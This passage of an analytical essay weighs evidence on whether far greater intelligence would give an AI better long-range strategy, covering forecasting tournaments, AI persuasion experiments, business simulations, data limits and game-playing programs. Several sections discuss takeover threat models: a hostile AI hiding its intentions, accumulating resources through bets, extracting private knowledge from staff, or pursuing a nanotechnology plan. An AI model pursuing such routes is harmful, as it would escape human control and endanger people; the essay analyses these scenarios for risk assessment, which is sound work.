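A score of 0.85 is close to what one would expect if the test measured something useful that was only one part of the job. The following calculation is not Barak and Edelman's, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose that overall fitness to run a large firm, including judgement, energy and experience, follows a bell curve, and that the executives are the fittest one in a thousand. The cut-off is then 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. To get the average fitness of everyone above it, divide the height of the curve at that point by the share of people beyond it:

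0.00337 / 0.001 = 3.37 standard deviations

If fitness and test scores have a correlation of 0.25, the executives' average score should be about a quarter as far above the mean:

0.25 × 3.37 = 0.84

This almost exactly matches the Swedish figure. The correlation would have to be about 0.32 if the executives were only the top one in a hundred, and about 0.21 if they were the top one in ten thousand.

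Even with a correlation of 0.25, under the same assumptions, a man who scores two standard deviations above the mean is about five times as likely as an average scorer to be in that top thousandth. At three standard deviations, he is about eleven times as likely. Most executives would still have lower scores, because so few men score that high.

In the calculation, each extra point on the test goes with the same average gain in fitness, however high the score. The Swedish data fit a steady benefit like this, often outweighed by other qualities, so they can't show that the benefit of intelligence runs out. They also don't show that intelligence causes the success, because something else, such as a good education, might improve both.

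Christiano considered this the weakest point in the essay. He noted that different mental abilities correlate only modestly, so someone with the ability a job needs may not get top marks on a test of a different ability. He added that executives also rely on long experience and that boards don't always pick the best candidate. If anything, he thought, the high pay of chief executives and their success in moving between companies suggest that ability has a large effect on how firms perform. He was even more sceptical of the inference from running a company to long-term planning in general.

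### Beyond the human range

Even an exact measurement of how intelligence affects people's long-range strategy would be little help in predicting how well a superintelligence would plan. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that all humans may be close together on the full scale of possible planning ability, so that luck and other qualities decide which of them succeeds. Similarly, a 50-point rating lead in chess gives an expected score of only 57%, so ratings are a poor guide to who will win a tournament among players that close together, even though all of them would lose to Stockfish.

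Barak agreed that he couldn't rule out the possibility that an IQ of 140 is little better than 120 for a chief executive, but that something new happens at the equivalent of 1,000. He said there was no evidence for it, whereas there was ample evidence that information processing helps with medium-term tasks.

Barak and Edelman also have a theoretical reason for doubting such a jump. Very simple computing machines differ in what they can calculate, but above a certain threshold every machine can calculate whatever any other can, given enough time and memory. They think humanity crossed a comparable threshold with language, and that its achievements have since depended on the resources of the whole system rather than on individual brains. In their example, Newton got further than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on.

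This comparison is flawed because the theorem does not account for speed, and nobody could run Stockfish by hand in time to make a move. Barak again answered that short-term AI would supply the speed and memory, and Kosoy again doubted that people could tell such an AI precisely what to do.

Barak and Kosoy also disagreed about whether leadership is a general talent. Barak thinks the best leaders were suited to their situations. Steve Jobs made Apple the world's largest company but failed with NeXT, and Abraham Lincoln might not have handled the Cold War or the 1970s energy crisis so well. Kosoy replied that one can say this about anyone. A mathematician who proves a brilliant theorem may get nowhere with the next problem. Circumstances matter even more in a competition, where equally talented people are working against you, but a large enough gap in talent can still produce very lopsided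 results.

Kosoy's reply seems logically sound. Jobs's record shows that a talented person can fail, but not that talent is useless, and his rivals were human too. However, the reply gives no evidence that a mind far above the human range would be a far better leader. Results from tasks where people and AI systems already compete are better evidence on this question than the careers of famous men.

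### How far ahead people can forecast

Leaders need charm, stamina and luck as well as foresight. Forecasting tournaments come closer to measuring foresight alone, because participants estimate the probabilities of future events and organizers later compare those estimates with what happened.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events. He found that the experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who say the experts are not to blame because large-scale history is too complex to forecast. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

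Another explanation is that the experts had never been able to learn to forecast well. Research described in the same paper finds that people develop expertise only where practice brings quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, but intelligence analysts may never find out. Anyone who forecasts events ten years away gets very little such practice in a lifetime. Tetlock's result could therefore reflect untrained judgement as well as an unpredictable world, and better training would improve only the judgement.

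His later Good Judgment Project showed that some people do forecast well over shorter periods. It scored forecasts by squared error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. In the first year, its superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. The superforecasters also did better than professional analysts with access to classified information.

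Superforecasters' skill let them predict further ahead. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, they were more accurate 300 days ahead than other forecasters were 100 days ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that used a different measure, how well forecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't. On that measure, superforecasters did as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

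Good judgement extended the useful range of forecasts by a factor of three to five, but only to somewhat less than a year. Barak and Edelman emphasize the limit more. They quote Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, because simple rules are enough for the easiest questions and effort doesn't help with the hardest. The 2016 paper instead concludes that limits to prediction are real but nothing suggests humans are close to them. Ordinary forecasters evidently weren't close, since the superforecasters did so much better.

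Kahneman and Klein also describe poker and warfare as uncertain activities in which the best moves nevertheless reliably improve the chance of success. A general who can't forecast the end of a war may still know which of two hills to occupy. Forecasting results are therefore only indirect evidence about strategy, though they are easier to measure.

### AI against the best forecasters

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. At the time, human professionals were comfortably ahead of AI in forecasting tournaments, but their lead has since almost vanished.

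Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or bots. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the following figures:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
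| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

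The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports a similar result from a different test. ForecastBench's dataset questions ask where a regularly updated series, such as a share price, will stand on some date, while its market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI had also ranked above them on market questions, the first AI to do so. Overall, the institute found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, and it says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

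However, its human figures are old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its estimate of how superforecasters would do on today's questions becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

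AI forecasters may also be copying the market prices they are shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, which leaves little room for independent judgement. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's 527 entrants with the prices they were given. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast. These results weaken the claim to original insight equally for AI systems and humans.

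On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Hindustan Times reports that the developer Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, calls such results closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

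The same writer thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. A language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. One bot read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels. He now thinks human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis they don't have time to do. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that AI's strength lies in processing information, but it also suggests that some of what looks like wisdom in people is a way of saving time.

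Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because AI has caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. If AI systems keep improving at other work while their forecasts remain only as accurate as superforecasters', that would suggest both are near the limit of what anyone can foresee on these questions. If AI forecasts become much more accurate than superforecasters', the limit is further off than Barak and Edelman supposed.

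All of this evidence covers only short periods. The Metaculus Cup has a horizon of four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from March 2026, notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved by then were mostly those with the shortest horizons. A new system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days.

### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman were sceptical about superhuman manipulation. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence can achieve. But people, unlike dogs, can follow arguments to some extent.

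*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

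The best human persuaders in each expert group could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who chose the issues, had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
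|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters' lower deficit comes from an analysis that estimates each experiment separately, in which the AI led the same debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average.

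The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it averaged 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing when their partner said something false.

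This is a real superhuman advantage, but it doesn't resemble intricate strategy. The AI didn't need a subtle plan for each listener, and a reader of the transcripts could presumably see what it was doing. Outside an experiment, however, nobody would make it write as slowly as a person.

In a fourth experiment, participants could give Save the Children any share of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with an unrelated chat. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity in earlier campaigns.

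Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

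The results go against any general claim that AI can't out-persuade trained people. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who made a prediction about getting people to act against their own interests. Someone who gives 20 pence to a children's charity may be happy to do so. Nobody has yet shown a comparable lead for AI when the stakes are high, when the audience knows and trusts the human, or when opponents have months to answer. Repeated conversations might sustain or even increase the effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

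### Running a business

Running a business is closer to Barak and Edelman's comparison of an AI chief executive with a human one. Vending-Bench, a test that the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, has a model run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee over a long series of decisions. In the first published results, the best models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance after the model misread a delivery schedule.

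Anthropic's Project Vend was a similar test with real customers. In its first trial, in 2025, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money, partly because it sold goods below cost and gave overly generous discounts. Anthropic reported better results from newer models later that year. These trials are now old for this field, so the early failures are weak evidence of what current models could do.

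Better results also wouldn't settle whether greater intelligence brings better long-range strategy. A computer can simulate a year of trading in hours, which makes the simulated work short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense. Nobody can speed up a real shop this way, but a month of selling snacks involves few decisions whose value takes years to appear.

Trading on prediction markets is another real test, with more money at stake. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio. A developer at Preseen, another forecasting startup, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. His return was the sixth-best in the history of the market he used, so luck may have played a large part. It is also unclear how much his AI contributed.

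Whatever explains the second record, it shows that short-term bets can add up to a large gain. Growing $35 into $1.94 million in seven months takes about 16 doublings, or one every two weeks. Someone could do that by making a series of good bets and reinvesting the proceeds, without seeing seven months ahead. An AI that planned only over short periods could gain resources the same way, but not for long, because large bets move prices.

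### From forecasts to strategy

A strategist needs to know what will happen if she does one thing rather than another, but most forecasting questions don't ask this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, separates ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts at the institute now expect gradual improvement but still think the systems trail top superforecasters on them.

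Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats and then continues for another year. A forecaster would rightly say that a Democratic victory makes a bad economy more likely, though the victory did nothing to cause it. A planner needs to know the causal effect of a decision, and one way to estimate it is to compare forecasts in which only the decision differs. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is a lot of work for a person but little for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

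Researchers at the institute are testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations over many centuries. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what it caused. This is also possible in chess, but not in a real country. A good result would show that an AI can reason about causes over a long game, but not that it could do so where nobody knows all the rules.

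AI forecasters also have trouble predicting AI progress, the subject most relevant to a future conflict with AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, both human and machine forecasters have underestimated it every year. The usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly may fail when the subject is changing quickly. If so, a human or AI planner who has to act during rapid technological change may be unable to rely on skills that work well in ordinary forecasting tournaments.

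Forecasts over several years remain almost untested. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better at these, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. Astral Codex Ten identifies one useful study of 25-year forecasts, all of them made by humans. An ideal test would remove every trace of modern events from an AI's knowledge and ask it to forecast them. That could show how far ahead the AI can forecast, but not whether it would make a good strategist, because people in the past can't respond to its decisions.

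## How far can thinking make up for missing information?

A chess engine doesn't need to gather information, because it has the whole position in memory. It can also try a line of play, see where it leads and take it back without affecting the game. A planner in the real world has neither advantage in full. A general doesn't know where all the enemy's units are, and he can't restart a battle if he dislikes the result. He can simulate it on a computer, but the simulation will only be as good as his information about the enemy.

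Real-world plans depend on data, and on experiments where nobody has collected the data. Experiments take time, use up materials and can attract attention, which matters to an AI hiding its intentions. Missing data is a separate problem from chaos, which makes forecasts inaccurate even when the forecaster has measured almost everything.

### Ten bits

A chess player can learn new facts just by thinking, because the rules determine the value of every position. But the rules of poker don't determine which cards an opponent holds, so a player can learn that only from an observation that would have been different if the cards were different.

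Information theorists call the general principle the data processing inequality. Let X be a fact about the world, Y the data someone has about it, and Z anything she works out from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The unit is the bit, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Good thinking can bring Z up to the limit, but no thinking can take it further. Y includes whatever she learned earlier, so a physicist can get more out of a photograph than a child can without breaking the rule.

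Suppose an engineer has 1,000 equally likely explanations for the failure of a new battery, and each trial she runs has a yes-or-no result. The best trial splits the remaining explanations in half. Nine trials can distinguish only 2^9 = 512 explanations, and ten can distinguish 1,024, so she needs at least ten. Her uncertainty is log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, and each trial removes at most one bit.

If each trial gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it supplies less information:

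1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.531 bits

Dividing 9.97 by 0.531 gives 18.8, so she needs about 19 trials to become nearly certain, even with the best design. With a simpler design, where she runs each of the ten trials three times and goes with the majority, she would use 30 trials and still pick the wrong explanation about one time in four.

The table shows how much the design matters if each trial takes a month and makes no errors.

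| Design | Trials | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Test one explanation at a time | about 500 on average | about 500 |
| Test every explanation separately, all at once | 999 | 1 |
| Split the explanations in half, one trial after another | 10 | 10 |
| Split them in half ten different ways, all at once | 10 | 1 |

The last row works because she can number the explanations from 0 to 999 and write each number with ten binary digits. The first trial tests whether the first digit of the true explanation's number is 1, the second tests the second digit, and so on. No trial depends on another's result, so all ten can start on the same day.

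A better thinker could therefore save the engineer more than 40 years. She could also reduce the number of trials by building an instrument with eight distinguishable readings instead of two. Each reading would then give up to three bits, so four trials would be enough. Old records might also rule out most of the explanations before she starts.

But she still needs at least as long as one trial takes. If a battery takes five years to show the fault, and nobody can speed up the ageing or find an earlier sign of the fault, the answer takes five years. Some trials also have to wait for others, as when a doctor needs the results at a low dose before it is safe to try a higher one. And there may be no trial that splits the explanations in half.

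The example also assumes that the true explanation is on the list. Thinking of that explanation takes intelligence, and this might be where a superintelligence has its largest advantage over people.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument for expecting a lot from very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern of binary digits. The pattern stops after 4,194,304 digits, about a month and a half later. Researchers work out that the digits form a grid, something like a picture, and they have ten years to think about it before the next grid arrives.

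By then two theories are left. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to simple rules. The first 128 digits of the second grid are enough to rule out the automaton theory. The researchers have to make a major revision to the projection theory after the third grid, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

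The senders turn out to be rather dim aliens whose computer is running the humans' universe as a simulation. The humans spend half a billion years, or three days for the aliens, talking their way onto the aliens' internet and tricking someone into mixing the ingredients for tiny machines.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame and would be seriously considering it, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He adds that it might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that showed a bent blade of grass.

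This is consistent with the data processing inequality. Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit with no connection to a quantity carries no information about it. He objects that people hear there is a limit and assume it is low. Ten bits pick out one hypothesis in about 1,000. About four million bits without repetition could in principle pick out one in 2^4,194,304, so the raw quantity of data is rarely the obstacle.

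titotal, a computational physicist and the blogger from the odds games against Stockfish, examined the apple claim in detail in 2023. On titotal's reading, the claim means that the AI would give the theory a decent probability, not just list it among countless others, which random typing could also do.

On this account, the first few frames are very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the way its markings shift suggests a solid object in three dimensions, and a third frame can reveal acceleration. The gains then shrink quickly, and frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20. A better camera doesn't help if it is recording the wrong thing, so a 400-megapixel picture taken in a dark room with the lens cap on is little more informative than a toy camera's.

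But falling apples don't show that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times as much. In ten seconds, the pull would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre. (titotal's post gives a tenth of that, apparently because it doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass.) To measure the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed one weighing about 160 kg, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

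A webcam would show both apples accelerating downwards at the same rate, not towards each other. This could be because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground exerts a constant force on everything above it. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so an AI that prefers simple theories would have little reason to choose it. The evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from tiny irregularities in Mercury's orbit and from the bending of starlight near the sun, observed during an eclipse. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics projects whose code contains neither theory.

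Pictures of a falling apple would favour Einstein's theory over Newton's only if they showed something that the two theories predict differently. By a rough calculation, the predictions differ by about a billionth of a metre over a one-metre fall, around a million times less than one webcam pixel would cover. A defender could reply that a picture can contain megabytes, while a program expressing Einstein's theory might take less than a kilobyte. But most of those megabytes describe the apple's colour, the light and the background, and by Yudkowsky's own rule, pixels that would look the same under either theory carry no information about which is right.

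titotal is right about the apple if the AI has to believe the theory, but Yudkowsky's wording allows the theory to be only an unlikely hypothesis. Such a hypothesis isn't much use to a planner, who would have to test it before relying on it. Even the humans in the story get further by reading a handful of the aliens' physics papers, and they learn far more from the experiments in them than the aliens did.

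As titotal acknowledges, no real AI would be limited to a few frames of a falling apple. It could start with centuries of published measurements, and nobody knows how many undiscovered conclusions those measurements support.

### Chollet and the cost of experience

François Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, made a broader argument about limits in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In an intelligence explosion, AIs design better AIs, which design still better ones, until they are far beyond human level. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

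In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet argues that a mind is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language later. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had few chances to use their intelligence. Today, Chollet writes, "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence", so improving the brain alone would be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. He adds that people with extraordinary IQs don't have extraordinary power.

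Yudkowsky agrees that every mind needs some experience but denies that it must need a lot. His example is a coin that may be biased. Someone who starts with no idea of the bias, and has seen M heads and N tails, should give the next flip this chance of being heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next flip. If the coin really lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate gets close to that within a dozen flips and very close within a couple of hundred. Someone who knew the bias from the start would have only a small, temporary advantage.

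This is a good reply to the claim that minds need a long upbringing, but coins are easy to flip. After 200 flips the estimate is still typically off by about three percentage points, and making it ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many flips, or 20,000. A drug company that wanted that many observations would have to find 20,000 patients, which is much harder.

His other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He sees no reason an AI couldn't outdo people in the same way at scientific reasoning. This example is less convincing, because AlphaGo Zero knew the rules exactly and could play as many games as it liked.

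Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who still have to wait for their computers, and guesses that their progress might speed up only 50 times. If so, about 2% of the time their research takes now is waiting that faster thinking couldn't shorten. Chollet evidently thinks the share is far larger. Neither had measured it, and it must differ between subjects, since AI researchers wait for programs to run and cancer researchers wait for patients to get better or worse.

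### Edison's 1,600 materials

The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied a similar argument to chess in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023). He argued that more computing power always helps a chess engine because the rules are simple and nothing is hidden, but that for most other work, knowledge matters at least as much. A physics student who has reached the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks won't get beyond it by reading 180 more. Lee therefore suspected that AI systems would level off at around human ability on many tasks.

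Learning things nobody yet knows takes trial and error. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials to find a good light-bulb filament, and armies find out which of their assumptions were wrong when a battle starts. Lee thinks a plan to take over the world with nanotechnology would need years of physical testing and extremely expensive machinery, which would require help from many people, and that those people would want to know what they were working on.

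He put this to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes such a plan. Bostrom answered that a smarter designer might avoid most of the testing. If one molecular structure works only when some quantity has one exact value, the designer could choose another that works whatever the value is, as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them.

Bostrom's answer exposes a gap in the ten-bit argument, because a planner doesn't always need to know which hypothesis is true. Suppose one battery design works under 900 of the engineer's 1,000 explanations. She can build it without running any trials and expect it to work nine times out of ten. If eight designs each work under a different 125 explanations, she only needs to know which group contains the true one, and she can find that out in three trials. But this only helps if such a design exists and she is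 right that it is robust. For machines that nobody has ever built, she may need to test that belief too.

Readers at Understanding AI argued with Lee about how far simulation could replace physical tests. Lee thought that every simulation simplifies, and that only a physical test can show whether it has left out something important. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specification. One reader answered that engineers simulate a skyscraper and get it right the first time, even when the design is new, rather than putting up one after another until one doesn't collapse.

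The skyscraper is a fair example of data standing in for tests, but those data came from a long history of testing steel and concrete, and from buildings that fell down. An AI could use the same records for anything close to existing engineering, but it would have much less data on self-replicating machines. The same reader made the stronger point that a dangerous AI could run some tests and still stay ahead of the people trying to stop it, if the tests were few and quick enough.

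Lee also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Much of what rocket engineers or weapons makers know is in private files or in their heads, and they couldn't put some of it into words. Lee therefore expects many specialised AIs rather than one that is best at everything. When a reader suggested that an AI could persuade people to share what they know, Lee answered that a company would become suspicious if a stranger kept asking its staff oddly specific questions. Another reader doubted this, because large organisations often fall for fraudulent emails. An AI that a company had put to work on its private files wouldn't need to persuade staff to tell it what the files contain.

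### What limits the returns to intelligence?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, looks for a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in days and the idea that they would add very little.

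Amodei borrows an idea from economics to ask how much extra intelligence is worth when other things are scarce. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help once it has run out of planes. He lists five things that could limit the value of extra intelligence in the same way.

| Limit | Example | How it might loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Experiments in glassware replace some that now need live animals |
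| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | AI helps to build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, and the tangled chemistry of the body | New tools isolate one effect at a time, though chaos remains |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials | Better science makes some trials shorter or unnecessary |
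| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Never |

Amodei expects these limits to hold a very intelligent AI back severely at first, then less as it finds ways around them. As an invented example, suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the six years to about three weeks, but the project still takes a little over four years. If the AI also finds a method that makes three-quarters of the experiments unnecessary, the total drops to about 13 months.

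His evidence that this can happen comes from biology, where he has worked. He thinks about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that enough talent could increase the rate tenfold or more. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also come late. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also believes most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

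CRISPR is the most persuasive of these examples, because part of the delay seems to have come from nobody making the connection. But anyone who studies only famous successes will overrate ingenuity, because they miss the equally ingenious ideas that failed as soon as someone tested them.

Amodei also expects AIs to build smarter AIs, but in a footnote quoted in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that factors other than intelligence will limit the effect. One commenter in the thread doesn't see how he can be confident that so many bottlenecks can't be worked around. That doubt is reasonable for minds far beyond the human range, but the commenter doesn't identify any workarounds, so it is a reason to question Amodei's confidence and not evidence for a faster pace.

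The essay describes what a well-behaved AI could do for people, but the list of limits would be different for a hostile one. Amodei notes that an AI that shares human values wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to go faster. A hostile AI could ignore the rules for clinical trials, but it would lose the open use of hospitals and laboratories, and the other four limits would apply to it just as strongly.

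### Winning without seeing the cards

Hidden information does not reliably protect weaker players. Poker players can't see their opponents' hands, yet programs beat leading professionals at the two-player game in 2017 and the six-player game in 2019.

A poker program can't deduce the other player's cards, but it can choose a way of playing that works well whatever they are. Suppose there is 100 in the pot, and the program bets another 100 either with a winning hand or as a bluff. The opponent has to pay 100 to call, and wins 200 if the bet was a bluff. If a share p of these bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when

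200p = 100(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/3. A program that bluffs exactly a third of the time leaves the opponent nothing to gain, since calling and folding do equally well on average. It could even announce the policy in advance. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only his own, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows such a strategy can't be exploited.

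Stratego is much larger, with about 10^535 possible game states according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, then has to work out the other's arrangement and capture the flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, the first program to reach the level of human experts. DeepNash learned an approximate equilibrium, including how to set up its pieces, by playing against itself. It doesn't look ahead as a chess engine does, because there are too many possible hidden arrangements. It reached third place among the expert players on the gaming site Gravon and won nearly all its matches against other programs.

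A newer agent plays above expert level. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for an online strategy game in which players build armies and conquer a map they can only partly see. Over two months on the public one-on-one ladder, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

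By the Elo formula, those scores correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 points, whereas Stockfish's estimated lead over the best human chess players is more than 700. Hidden information may partly explain the smaller leads, since even the best player sometimes guesses wrong about where the enemy is. But chess engines have had decades of development, and this agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, so a longer effort might increase its lead.

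The agent was rewarded only for winning or losing, at the end of a long game. Barak and Edelman expected this kind of learning to fail on long tasks because too few attempts would succeed. But an agent playing a copy of itself wins about half its games however weak it is, and a lost game wastes almost no time. Straka and colleagues released a simulator that produces more than 40 million frames of the game per second on one processor. A person watching one frame a second without stopping would need over 15 months to see one second of its output.

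### Where nobody has a simulator

These programs have complete information about their games except for the opponent's hidden cards, pieces or armies. In Stratego, the opponent can arrange the pieces in a very large number of ways, but the rules define all of them. The program can therefore practise against every kind of arrangement before it plays a real opponent, and the pieces will move in the real game as they did in practice.

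A reader of Understanding AI argued that geopolitics is the same kind of problem as a board game, only more complicated. A planner gives each possible reply a probability and picks the action with the best expected result. Another reader answered that in real life nobody knows all the rules. Hardly anyone expected Russia's army to get so bogged down in Ukraine, and people have to find out by trial how well one weapon works against another.

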